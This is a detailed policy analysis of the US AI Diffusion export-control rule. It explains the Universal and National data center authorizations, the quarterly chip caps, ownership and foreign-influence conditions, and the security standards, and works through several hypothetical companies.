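The objection is sound if the limits were meant to keep each country's stock of chips at a safe level, because they did not do that. Ten companies the size of the one in the example could together have placed 700,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, about 14 times the country allocation. Rhodium Group noted that countries could get around their caps by partnering with approved cloud companies. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most of each company's computing power in the United States and partner countries, which fits Rhodium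 Group's reading of the rule's aims.

### How close the large cloud companies were

The best available estimates come from Patel and colleagues, who used SemiAnalysis's own model of the data center industry. In January 2025 they expected all the major American cloud companies to keep well over 50 percent of their computing power in the United States for the next few years, and safely more than 75 percent in listed destinations. More than ten gigawatt-scale American campuses were due to expand over the next two years, which would have increased the companies' total computing power and the amount they could place abroad.

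The 7 percent limit seems to have been closer for at least one of them, Microsoft. Patel and colleagues wrote that the company would be "right up against the line" with its planned investments in Malaysia, and so could not take over much of the capacity that other companies might have to give up there. They did not name the limit, but a problem confined to one country suggests the 7 percent rule. Malaysia was an unusually large market. By their count, developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity there over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Elsewhere in the analysis, they wrote that American cloud companies were highly unlikely to reach either the 7 or the 25 percent limit, so Microsoft's position in Malaysia looks like an exception.

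They described Oracle as "way over the limitations", again without naming the limit. When Glueck criticized the rule a few weeks later, he gave no figures for how Oracle's chips were distributed. If the estimate was right, Oracle could not have complied just by slowing its expansion abroad. For example, a company with 10 percent of its computing power in one of the other destinations would have had to move some of those chips out or increase its total computing power by about 43 percent, with all the new chips in other countries.

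## The National authorization: one country at a time, with a cap on computing power

A company with no tie to a listed destination, or with too few chips to use the Universal authorization's percentage limits, could apply for a National authorization instead. This let it install up to a fixed amount of computing power in one country, however many chips it owned elsewhere. The company had to tell BIS more than a Universal applicant did and accept conditions it could not know in advance. It might also have to wait for its government to reach an arrangement with the United States.

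### Who could apply

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened the National authorization to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent outside the embargoed destinations. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, gives a similar test based on headquarters. Neither document excludes companies from the United States or the 18 partners.

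The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) described the authorizations as separate tracks, Universal for companies from listed destinations and National for companies from elsewhere. Most applicants would probably have divided that way, but the rule did not require it.

The wider reading matters for small companies. A British cloud company with 50,000 H100-equivalents in total could have placed only 3,500 of them in Malaysia under the Universal authorization's 7 percent limit. With a National authorization, it could have installed all 50,000 there by mid-2025, because that limit applied only to companies with Universal status.

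The data center could also be in a listed destination. A Malaysian company that wanted to build in Germany could not use the AIA exception, so it might apply for a National authorization for Germany. The cap would be the same as in any other country.

### A separate approval for each country

Hughes Hubbard gave the example of "Company Y", which has its headquarters in Mumbai and wants to run large data centers in Kenya and Israel. It qualifies because it is based in India, but it needs one National authorization for Kenya and another for Israel. An authorization for India would not cover either country.

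BIS did not explain why it kept this limit from the October 2024 programme. One likely reason is that several parts of the decision depended on the country. BIS could set extra requirements based on the location's risks and ask the host government for assurances. The cap also applied country by country.

Although each National authorization covered only one country, a validated end user could reexport chips to another of its own authorized locations. If Company Y held authorizations for both Kenya and Israel, it could apparently have moved chips from Kenya to Israel without a further licence, as long as it stayed within its cap in Israel. The 60-day notice for moving chips between countries applied only to Universal holders. BIS seems to have expected some moves, because it listed relocation among the reasons a chip would stop counting towards a company's cap.

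### The application

As in the Universal tier, the owner of the chips applied for the authorization. If a different company operated them, it needed its own National authorization. Companies that would own and operate a data center together were to apply jointly.

Three other differences made the National procedure less predictable:

- **Timing.** BIS's 30-day commitment covered only Universal applications. National applicants had to rely on the End-User Review Committee's general deadline, which could pause.
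- **Conditions.** Because BIS could add to the Guidelines for National applicants, Company Y might have received different terms for Kenya and Israel.
- **New sites.** A Universal holder could add a data center by giving 180 days' notice. The National provisions had no equivalent, so a company that wanted a second site in the same country would presumably have had to ask BIS to amend its authorization.

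In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) explained that data center developers borrow heavily and plan on finding customers quickly. If approval comes late, loan payments may fall due while the building is still empty. Harithas expected many owners to avoid this risk by leasing their buildings to Universal holders, who could install chips at once.

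Hughes Hubbard expected suppliers to favour companies on the public list of validated end users, because those companies could receive large orders without waiting for a licence.

Suppliers would declare shipments under code C77, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. The electronic filing system accepted this code for any country outside the embargoed group, but each authorization covered only one country. Suppliers therefore had to check for themselves that a shipment was going to the approved country.

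### Customers

A National holder had to list its current and potential customers when it applied, then send BIS an updated list of current customers twice a year. Universal holders did not have to do either.

Customer lists matter because a cloud company can let a foreign customer use a chip without moving it. Harithas, using data from SemiAnalysis, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If a Malaysian landlord had also owned the chips and applied for a National authorization, BIS would have learned from the list that ByteDance was a customer. An American company with a Universal authorization could have rented computing power to ByteDance without naming it in a regular report, although the limits on use would still have applied.

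### Checking that chips stayed in the country

A National applicant also had to describe how it could verify that its chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers".

A ping measures how long a signal takes to travel from a server to another machine and back. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 200 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer.

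The method has two weaknesses. A fast reply shows only that some machine is nearby, so the operator also needs a way to prove which chip answered, such as a secret key stored in the hardware. The measured distance may also not show which side of a border a chip is on. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is about 25 kilometres from central Singapore, so the round-trip times differ by only about a quarter of a millisecond. Ordinary network delays could hide that difference, although measurements from several servers would help.

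BIS asked only for an overview of the company's ability to verify location. It did not require pings, set an accuracy standard or say how often a company should check.

### Two provisions on government assurances

The rule contained two different provisions on the role of foreign governments in the National tier.

The section on applications, § 748.15, provided that before BIS granted an authorization, government-to-government assurances "may be sought" from the country where the company wanted to operate.

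Paragraph 12 of the Guidelines was stricter. It made a company in one of the other destinations eligible for the National tier only if its government had a "government-to-government arrangement" with the United States. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the company's status.

The two provisions therefore differed in which government they involved and in whether its participation was compulsory. For a Malaysian company building in Malaysia, the government would be the same under both. For Company Y's data center in Kenya, § 748.15 concerned the Kenyan government and paragraph 12 the Indian one, so together they could have required an arrangement with India and allowed BIS to ask Kenya for assurances as well. The condition in paragraph 12 did not apply to a company headquartered in a listed destination, but BIS could still seek assurances from the country hosting its data center.

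Commentators read the requirement differently. Hughes Hubbard concluded that an arrangement would be necessary. Harithas wrote that applicants were "strongly encouraged" to secure an assurance first, a phrase that appears in neither provision. Later in the same analysis, however, Harithas called formal government assurances a requirement.

The stricter reading has better support in the text. Section 748.15 required National applicants to follow the Guidelines, which included paragraph 12. On that reading, "may be sought" also let BIS approach the host government, but did not remove the condition about the company's own government. But Hughes Hubbard went too far in suggesting that Universal holders also needed an arrangement before they could operate in a country. For them, paragraph 12 dealt only with the collapse of an existing arrangement.

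BIS did not define "arrangement" in either provision. The White House described government-to-government arrangements as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. It said a country could double its allocation through such an arrangement, but did not connect these arrangements to the National authorization.

The meaning of the word could have determined which companies were able to apply at first. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given assurances was empty. If only those assurances counted, no company from the other destinations yet met the condition in paragraph 12. If a looser agreement was enough, some companies might have qualified immediately. Harithas thought companies in the United Arab Emirates were well placed, partly because their government already had a memorandum of understanding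 with the United States.

### The quarterly caps

The National authorization limited the total computing power a company could install in the approved country. The cap rose every quarter until the start of 2027 and then stayed the same for the rest of that year.

The table gives each cap in TPP, H100-equivalents and GB300s (a newer Nvidia chip). The author calculated the conversions, using 60,000 TPP per GB300, the figure implied by Harithas's conversion of the final cap.

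| Period | Cap in TPP | H100-equivalents | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 10,550 |
| April–June 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 15,825 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 21,100 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 26,375 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 31,650 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 44,837 |
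| July–September 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 58,025 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 71,212 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

The TPP figures look arbitrary, but each one is an exact multiple of 15,825, the TPP of one H100. For example:

633,000,000 ÷ 15,825 = 40,000

BIS evidently chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them into computing power. The cap rose by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that. The White House also described the final cap as 320,000 advanced chips.

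#### What counted towards the cap

Each figure was a limit on the total installed, including chips from earlier quarters. A company with 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could therefore add only 20,000 in the next quarter, when the limit was 60,000. Chips that failed, went missing, moved elsewhere or changed owners no longer counted, so the company could replace them.

The cap applied to each company in each country, and BIS did not limit how many companies could hold an authorization. Five companies with authorizations for Malaysia could together have installed 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2027, and one company with authorizations for five countries could have installed the same total across them.

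BIS did not say whether the National caps included chips exported before 2025, which it excluded from the country allocations. They probably did, because the caps covered a company's installed base. BIS also did not say whether two subsidiaries of the same parent would share one cap or have one each. The Universal authorization's percentages, by contrast, expressly covered a company together with its parents and subsidiaries. BIS could have settled the matter for a particular company by adding conditions.

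BIS published three years of caps to help companies plan. It set none for 2028 or later and intended to review the figures each year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

### Were the caps a year behind the frontier?

BIS based the caps on an analysis of how large the clusters used to train the largest AI models would need to be, and how fast they would grow. It wanted each cap to be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The rule did not include the analysis.

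Readers can still infer the forecast from the table. If each cap equals the size of a leading cluster one year earlier, BIS expected leading clusters to have about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, 270,000 in late 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026.

Colossus, the Memphis cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, began operating with 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The National cap reached 100,000 in October 2025. Harithas described that cap as three times the size of Colossus, but it only equaled the cluster's size at launch.

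By mid-2025, the largest clusters were somewhat ahead of the forecast. Musk said in July 2025 that Colossus had 230,000 chips in operation, including 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. The others were H100s and H200s. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, according to the think tank IFP, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. If a GB200 counts as about 2.3, like the closely related B200, Colossus had roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents, compared with an implied forecast of 220,000 for that quarter. The cap did not reach 270,000 until October 2026, about 15 months later.

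The gap was likely to widen considerably for clusters built in 2026. Musk also said in July 2025 that a second site would soon start receiving its first 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. At the lower B200 rate, all of these chips together equal about 1.25 million H100s, nearly four times the final National cap. If half of them were running by the end of 2026, the cap at the end of 2027 would allow about half the computing power of a cluster that was already a year old.

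The table would also have produced a delay longer than 12 months. The cap stayed at 320,000 throughout 2027, so the 12-month rule would imply that leading clusters did not grow during 2026. But BIS wrote elsewhere in the rule that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year. On BIS's implied forecast, the cap in December 2027 would have matched a leading cluster from early 2026, almost two years earlier.

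The caps were still large relative to most countries' computing capacity. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* estimates Europe's total operational capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. A single National holder could have installed 120,000 in one country at that time. The comparison is rough because estimates of national totals vary widely. RAND counts roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, while Harithas cites a SemiAnalysis projection that American companies would have 14.3 million AI accelerators there by the end of 2025.

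#### What the caps could prevent

A company within the caps could still train a model using 10^26 operations, the threshold for controlled model weights. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the 40,000 H100s allowed in early 2025 would take about 73 days to perform that many operations, and the 320,000 allowed in 2027 would take about nine. A separate paragraph of the Guidelines prohibited companies from training such models outside the listed destinations without permission. The caps were a second safeguard, limiting what a company could do if it broke that rule.

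That safeguard was weaker if companies worked together. RAND discusses distributed training, in which developers use several separate clusters to train one model. Two National holders in the same country could in principle have pooled 640,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. But the cluster that a cloud provider acting alone could use for training would normally be smaller than its cap, because it needs many of its chips to serve customers.

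### The 2026 cap in newer chips

The H100 dates from 2022. A company buying chips in 2026 would more likely have ordered Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. At 36,000 TPP each, the cap of 270,000 H100-equivalents for late 2026 would allow about 118,700 B200s. For GB300s, the calculation is:

4,272,750,000 ÷ 60,000 = 71,212

Harithas argued that the caps "shrink dramatically" as chips improve, and estimated that the final cap would equal only about 41,000 chips of the kind available in 2027. As chips improve, the cap allows fewer of them but the same total computing power when measured in TPP. For example, 84,400 GB300s have as much TPP as 320,000 H100s. A fixed cap becomes tighter mainly because leading companies keep adding computing power.

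Newer chips do reduce the useful computing power the cap allows in one way, because TPP is calculated at whichever bit length gives the highest result. The GB300's TPP of 60,000 comes from 4-bit operations, at which it is especially fast and which developers use mostly to run finished models. At 16 bits, a common format for training, it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, although its TPP is 3.8 times as high. For 16-bit work, 71,212 GB300s would perform like about 180,000 H100s, a third fewer than the nominal cap of 270,000.

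### Comparing the two tiers in one country

Which tier allowed more chips in one country depended on the company's size. The author's arithmetic gives the point at which a 7 percent share equals the final National cap:

320,000 ÷ 0.07 = 4,571,429

In 2027, a Universal holder could therefore place more computing power in one of the other destinations than a National holder could only if it owned more than about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide. This threshold was lower in earlier years because the National cap was lower.

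| Period | National cap in H100-equivalents | Total a Universal holder needed for the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 40,000 | About 571,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 100,000 | About 1.43 million |
| October–December 2026 | 270,000 | About 3.86 million |
| 2027 | 320,000 | About 4.57 million |

The White House expected the 7 percent share to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". For 7 percent to equal even 200,000 H100-equivalents, a company would need about 2.9 million in total, so the estimate could apply only to very large companies.

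For smaller companies, the Universal authorization was better for building in many countries, while the National one allowed more chips in a single country. An American company with 1 million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia as a Universal holder, or 270,000 by late 2026 as a National holder if BIS had approved it.

A National authorization might have suited Oracle. Harithas wrote that the company's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed its 7 percent limit, and that it could respond by expanding in listed destinations. Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. Even if Oracle spent the full $6.5 billion on chips, it could buy only 260,000 H100s at that price, which would have fit under the National cap for late 2026.

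Oracle could also have supplied its data centers in the 18 partners under the AIA exception, which had no quantity limit. With that exception and a National authorization for Malaysia, it would not have needed Universal status, so none of the Universal percentages would have applied. But it would have needed another National authorization, or ordinary licences, for large data centers in each of the other destinations. BIS did not say whether it would approve an American company that chose this route to avoid the 7 percent limit, and the End-User Review Committee could have refused.

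## Ownership and foreign ties of the operator

Paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 13 of the Guidelines set conditions on who owned a company, whom it worked with and whose equipment it used. A company could fail to qualify on these grounds even if it stayed within every limit on computing power. The conditions applied to every company that needed an authorization, and one data center could involve more than one such company.

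### Which companies needed an authorization

The Bureau of Industry and Security required only the owner of the chips and any separate operator to have an authorization, but other companies could also be involved in the application.

| Role | What the company needed |
|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Its own authorization |
| Operator of the chips, if a different company | Its own authorization |
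| Owner of the building, or a security contractor | No authorization, but possibly a signed statement about conditions the applicant did not control |
| Customer renting computing power | No authorization, though a National holder had to name it to BIS |

A Universal applicant had to attach these statements to its application, while a National applicant had to provide them during the review.

If an American cloud company installed chips in a Malaysian property company's building in Johor and had a Malaysian contractor run them, the regulation would have required the contractor to hold the same kind of authorization as the cloud company, a Universal one. The contractor could not get that unless its ultimate parent was in a listed destination, so the American company would have had to run the chips itself or hire an operator from a listed destination. BIS's explanation of the rule was looser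 and required only that both companies hold "a VEU authorization".

The rule also affected financing. If a leasing company bought the chips and rented them to a cloud company that ran them, both companies needed an authorization, even if the leasing company never entered the data center.

BIS did not define "operator" in these provisions. A customer renting chips by the hour was probably not an operator, because BIS treated accessing computing power as a separate role. A customer that leased a whole cluster and managed it with its own staff would have been harder to classify.

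### Track record and military ties

Paragraph 1 required a company to have a record of meeting security standards at large data centers and complying with US export controls, or a credible plan to do so. It required the same for respecting human rights. A new company could therefore qualify based on its plans. The company also had to show how it would meet these standards in one of the other destinations. Read literally, this requirement applied even to a Malaysian company that wanted to build only in Germany.

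Paragraph 2 was stricter. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries had to be "free of ties" to military and military-intelligence end users, and so did their staff in their professional roles. Ties included research agreements and joint activities. The paragraph made no exception for small or old contracts that were still running.

The reach of the ban depended on two definitions elsewhere in the export regulations. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military end user as any of the following:

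- a country's armed services, national guard or national police;
- most government intelligence organizations;
- any person or company whose work is intended to support military uses, such as making or repairing weapons.

This definition names no country. The section that contains it restricts exports only for military users from seven countries, including China and Russia, but paragraph 2 used the definition without that limit. Read literally, paragraph 2 would have disqualified an American cloud company that did joint research with the Pentagon, or an Emirati company that did the same with its own country's army.

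BIS probably did not intend this. The heading of paragraph 2 refers to "foreign" ties, which suggests that BIS did not mean to cover ties to the Pentagon, and BIS had narrowed one of its application questions to military ties in embargoed destinations. But an Emirati company could not have been sure, because the UAE's army is foreign to the United States.

The definition of military-intelligence end users is narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists agencies from ten countries, including the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU. It can also cover unlisted military intelligence bodies in those countries, but not those of Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

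### Following US rules on investment in China

Paragraph 3 required foreign companies to follow US outbound investment rules as if they were American. According to *Outbound Investment Control Regime Goes Live* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, these Treasury Department rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit US persons from making some investments in advanced semiconductors, quantum information technology and highly capable AI systems, and require them to notify the government of others.

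The US outbound investment rules apply when a US person makes a covered type of investment involving a covered foreign person. *US Outbound Investment Regulations*, a guide from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that the presidential order behind the rules named only China as a country of concern.

Apart from the Diffusion rule, US law generally left a Saudi company free to invest in a Chinese AI developer. To hold either authorization, the company would have had to follow the same investment rules as an American company, including the prohibitions on certain deals. It would have sent any notification to BIS instead of the Treasury, and BIS did not let authorization holders use one of the exceptions available to American investors.

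The duty extended to parents and subsidiaries, so if a state investment fund owned the Saudi company, the fund's investments in China could have put the authorization at risk. Hughes Hubbard described companies that accepted these terms as voluntarily submitting to US jurisdiction outside US territory in return for chips.

### Removing chips and network equipment

Paragraph 3 also required a company to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on:

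- advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, from companies based in embargoed destinations;
- advanced networking equipment from the same companies;
- any equipment or services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of communications products that threaten US national security.

In addition, the company had to comply with decisions under a Commerce Department programme that can prohibit or restrict technology deals involving foreign adversaries.

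For chips and networking equipment, the ban depended on where the manufacturer was headquartered. It covered a switch made in Malaysia by a Chinese company but not one made in China by an American company. This part of the ban did not cover Chinese chips below the 3A090.a thresholds.

BIS did not define "supply chain dependencies" in the Guidelines, reproduced by CustomsMobile. A strict reading would have required a company to remove every listed switch and router. A looser reading would have let it keep a few old devices if it had other suppliers and could operate without those devices. BIS asked in the application instructions for a plan to "limit" such equipment, which fits the looser reading, but the word "eliminated" in paragraph 3 favours the strict one.

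The wording also left unclear whether the sentence on equipment applied to a validated end user's parents and subsidiaries. The sentence on investment expressly covered them, but the one on equipment mentioned only the validated end user. If it also applied to parents, a telephone operator that owned a data center company might have had to replace equipment throughout its mobile network.

BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet the main security and staff-vetting standards, but it gave them no extra time to replace equipment. A company had to show that it had already ended the dependency.

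### Reporting Chinese shareholders, lenders and partners

Chinese investment and joint ventures did not automatically disqualify a company under paragraph 3, but the company had to report them. The duty covered shares, rights to acquire shares, debts and similar obligations held by either of two groups:

- companies and other entities based in embargoed destinations;
- people and organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements, or the Treasury's main sanctions list.

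An ordinary Chinese citizen with a few shares was in neither group. A company also had to report every joint venture or other cooperative activity, however small, with members of these groups.

There was one exception, for small investments in a company whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a listed destination. The investment had to be below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. The two limits are equal for a company worth $100 million:

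$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

The limit was therefore $500,000 for a company worth $50 million and $1 million, or 0.01 percent of the shares, for one worth $10 billion. Investors that were affiliated or acted together counted as one investor, as did agencies of the same embargoed government.

The exception was open to companies listed in London but not to those listed in Riyadh, Abu Dhabi, Kuala Lumpur or Singapore, which had to report even the smallest holding by a Chinese fund. That could have been difficult, because investors often hold listed shares through brokers and custodians, and the share register shows those firms' names instead of the investors'.

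### The test for foreign ownership, control or influence

Paragraph 13 required the company and its parents and subsidiaries to have no "foreign ownership, control, or influence" (FOCI) factors related to embargoed destinations, so a reported investment could be a reason for refusal. BIS took the test from 32 CFR 117.11, part of the rules for American contractors that handle classified information.

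Under those rules, as reproduced in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), a contractor is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract or influence over the choice of directors. It counts "whether or not exercised", according to *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, a summary from the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

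Officials weigh eight factors together:

- any record of spying on American targets;
- any record of transferring technology without permission;
- compliance with US laws and contracts;
- the sensitivity of the information involved;
- the source and extent of the foreign influence, including minority holdings;
- security agreements between the governments;
- ownership or control by a foreign government;
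- any other sign that foreigners can influence the company.

No percentage of foreign ownership is automatically safe or disqualifying. A contractor reports its foreign interests on a standard form, and the responsible agency decides whether the contractor is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), how serious the risk is and what would reduce it.

| Position of the foreign owner | Possible remedy for a defence contractor |
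|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | A board resolution certifying that the owner will have no unauthorized access to classified information |
| A right to a board seat, but no effective control | A security control agreement, with at least one security-cleared American as an outside director |
| Effective ownership or control | A special security agreement that keeps the owner in a minority on the board, or a transfer of its voting rights to security-cleared Americans |

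If the influence comes from something other than ownership, a contractor may have to change a loan, reduce its foreign income or separate the part of the business that does classified work.

BIS changed the test to count only influence from embargoed destinations, so Saudi state ownership of a Saudi operator was not a problem in itself. It also added the company's financial viability and any counterintelligence concerns about its owners and senior managers. BIS borrowed the list of factors but did not mention the remedies or explain what should replace the original concern with classified information, which most commercial data centers do not hold.

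BIS probably intended officials to weigh the FOCI factors, as they do for contractors, and to refuse companies that a Chinese investor could influence. The words "no" FOCI factors suggest instead that any Chinese stake was disqualifying, but then it would have made little sense for paragraph 3 to require companies to report Chinese shareholders and exempt the smallest holdings.

The Defense Department later made its own proposal to extend FOCI reviews beyond classified work. *The Pentagon Enters Its Mitigation Era*, a briefing by the law firm Dechert, reports that the reviews would cover some unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The department took comments on the proposal, *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (Federal Register, 2026), until 6 July 2026.

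### A worked example

A hypothetical Malaysian operator, worth $2 billion and listed in Kuala Lumpur, applies for a National authorization to build data centers in Johor. A Chinese state-owned fund holds 8 percent of its shares and appoints one of its nine directors. The operator also runs a joint venture with a Shenzhen software company, and its existing data centers use network equipment from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019 and the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List since 2021.

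| Fact | Did the operator have to report it? | Did it have to end it? | Could it block approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese fund's 8 percent stake and board seat | Yes | Not automatically | Yes, under paragraph 13 |
| Joint venture with the Shenzhen company | Yes | Only if it broke the investment rules or involved a banned military tie | Yes, if it did either or gave the partner influence over the operator |
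| Huawei network equipment | Yes, in effect, because the operator had to show how it had dealt with it | Yes, at least to the point where it no longer depended on it | Yes, until it had done so |

The shareholder is the most uncertain part of the application. The stake is far above $1 million, so it would be reportable even if the company were listed in London. An American defence contractor with such a shareholder might need only a security control agreement. The Malaysian operator had no equivalent procedure, although BIS could add conditions to a National authorization and might have accepted a similar arrangement. It would have been safer for the fund to give up its board seat before the operator applied, or to sell its shares.

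The rules for the joint venture would depend on the partner's business. If the partner sold accounting software to shops, the operator might only need to report the venture. If the partner also maintained software for Chinese weapons, the venture would be a banned tie under paragraph 2. If the partner developed advanced AI models, the Treasury's rules could prohibit any new investment by the operator.

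The Huawei equipment is the clearest problem, and the operator could solve it by paying to replace the equipment. It would need to do so before approval, or at least show that it could operate without the equipment. Using other equipment only in the new building might not have been enough, because paragraph 3 referred to the company's dependencies, not just the new site's.

### How demanding the conditions were

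The conditions were much easier to meet for large American cloud companies, which already had to follow the outbound investment rules as US persons. Gulf and Southeast Asian companies were more likely to have to change existing relationships, and might also have needed the cooperation of a parent company whose main business was unrelated to data centers.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* concluded that the authorizations forced data centers into "further decoupling from China". This is accurate for network equipment and advanced chips but overstated for shareholders and joint ventures, because a company could keep some of them if it reported them and they gave no Chinese party influence over it. Harithas, in an analysis also published by CSIS, wrote more generally that companies could import more chips if they cut supply chain ties with China and met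 strict standards.

A large Chinese customer could have been a problem too. The rules for defence contractors list reducing foreign income as a possible remedy, which implies dependence on such income can be a form of influence. A Malaysian operator that earned most of its revenue from ByteDance might have had difficulty with paragraph 13 even if it had no Chinese shareholders.

The conditions in the four paragraphs did not apply to ordinary licences or the small-order exception, so companies could avoid them by buying fewer chips. The separate restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers still applied. The hypothetical operator could have sought 20,000 H100s under Malaysia's country allocation without replacing its Huawei equipment, but it would have had to compete with other buyers for the allocation of about 50,000.

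The operator could also have leased its building to a holder of a Universal authorization that owned and ran the chips. Harithas expected many data center owners to do this to avoid delays, and the ownership conditions gave them another reason. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 13 covered the authorized company and its corporate group, not an unrelated landlord. The operator could have kept its Chinese shareholder and earned rent, but the American company would have sold the computing power.

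## Physical, cyber and personnel security standards

A company that met the ownership conditions still had to protect its buildings, computers and chips. Paragraphs 14 to 18 of the Guidelines, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, set the standards. BIS took most of them from documents that the US government had written for its own networks, suppliers and buildings.

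Companies would not have had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 until 15 January 2026, eight months after paragraphs 16 and 17, which cover shipping and disposal. If BIS had enforced the rule, a company approved in mid-2025 could have received chips for several months before it had to meet the main standards.

### Security controls and outside assessors

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that US agencies use. Until 2026 it sorted services into low, moderate and high levels, according to the harm that a security failure could cause. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that only 17 percent of the authorizations in use at 24 large agencies in April 2023 were for high-level services.

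Paragraph 14 required data centers to follow NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a way "consistent with" FedRAMP High. The FedRAMP High baseline contains about 410 controls from the catalogue, and paragraph 14 required data centers to add nine more.

| Control | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Give people access to systems according to their roles |
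| AT-2(1) | Include practical exercises, such as simulated phishing, in security training |
| CA-8(3) | Test whether intruders could get past the building's physical defences |
| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of banned software and block it |
| CM-11(2) | Let only users with special privileges install software |
| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entrances at all hours |
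| PM-3 | Budget for security |
| PS-7 | Apply security rules to the staff of contractors and other outside providers |

Some of these requirements added little to FedRAMP High, which already included PS-7 and required a list of approved software, which is stricter than a list of banned software.

A company did not need a FedRAMP authorization, which usually required a US agency to sponsor the provider. Four providers told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, and a Malaysian company with no US government customers would have had little chance of finding one.

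An outside assessor had to attest each year that the company met the NIST requirements, and the company had to make the attestation available to BIS. The assessor had to be recognized by the FedRAMP office and to have completed the certification of a FedRAMP High provider.

Paragraph 14 also put advanced model weights, and the secret techniques that developers use to train advanced models, in the highest federal category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The techniques are harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. A data center operator has little control over what a customer's engineers say.

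### Buildings, guards and tampering

Every data center of an authorized company had to have:

- no windows in the areas that house the servers;
- either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time;
- construction that followed three sections of a US military building standard.

The building standard is the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), which covers rooms for handling especially sensitive intelligence, known as SCIFs, and rooms for secret "special access" programmes. BIS cited one section from each of the parts on perimeter walls, perimeter doors and electronic security systems, but nothing from the parts on soundproofing or on stopping electronic signals from leaking out. It also did not require the government accreditation that a SCIF needs.

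A company could install an intrusion detection system instead of running patrols, but control PE-3(3) separately required guards at entrances around the clock.

The operator also needed hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, and a security plan based on who might attack, where the site was weak, how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do.

BIS also required procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but did not say who might seize them. The guards and walls would help against thieves. If a host government or its army seized the chips, a company could do little except erase data and encryption keys or disable the chips remotely, and that might break local law if a court had ordered the seizure.

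Paragraph 14 referred to "the VEU's datacenters" and did not limit the term to sites that received chips under the authorization. Read literally, it covered, for example, an American cloud company's older datacenters in Virginia as well as its new one in Johor.

### Cybersecurity for AI systems

Paragraph 15 made some voluntary advice compulsory. Companies had to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They also had to take the recommended actions for each cybersecurity goal that the sheet cites from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

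Much of the advice is standard security practice. For example, the NSA recommends encrypting model weights in storage, keeping the encryption keys in a separate hardware security module, and using phishing-resistant login methods.

The sheet suited cloud companies poorly because the NSA wrote it for defence contractors and owners of national security systems that run AI made by someone else. When a cloud company rents out chips, its customer often runs the AI system. The company can secure the building, the network and the machines, but it may be unable to see the customer's model or check how the customer has set it up. BIS did not explain how the company and its customer should divide the work.

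Operators also had to keep logs of how customers and staff used their systems, including fine-tuning tools and connections to other companies' software.

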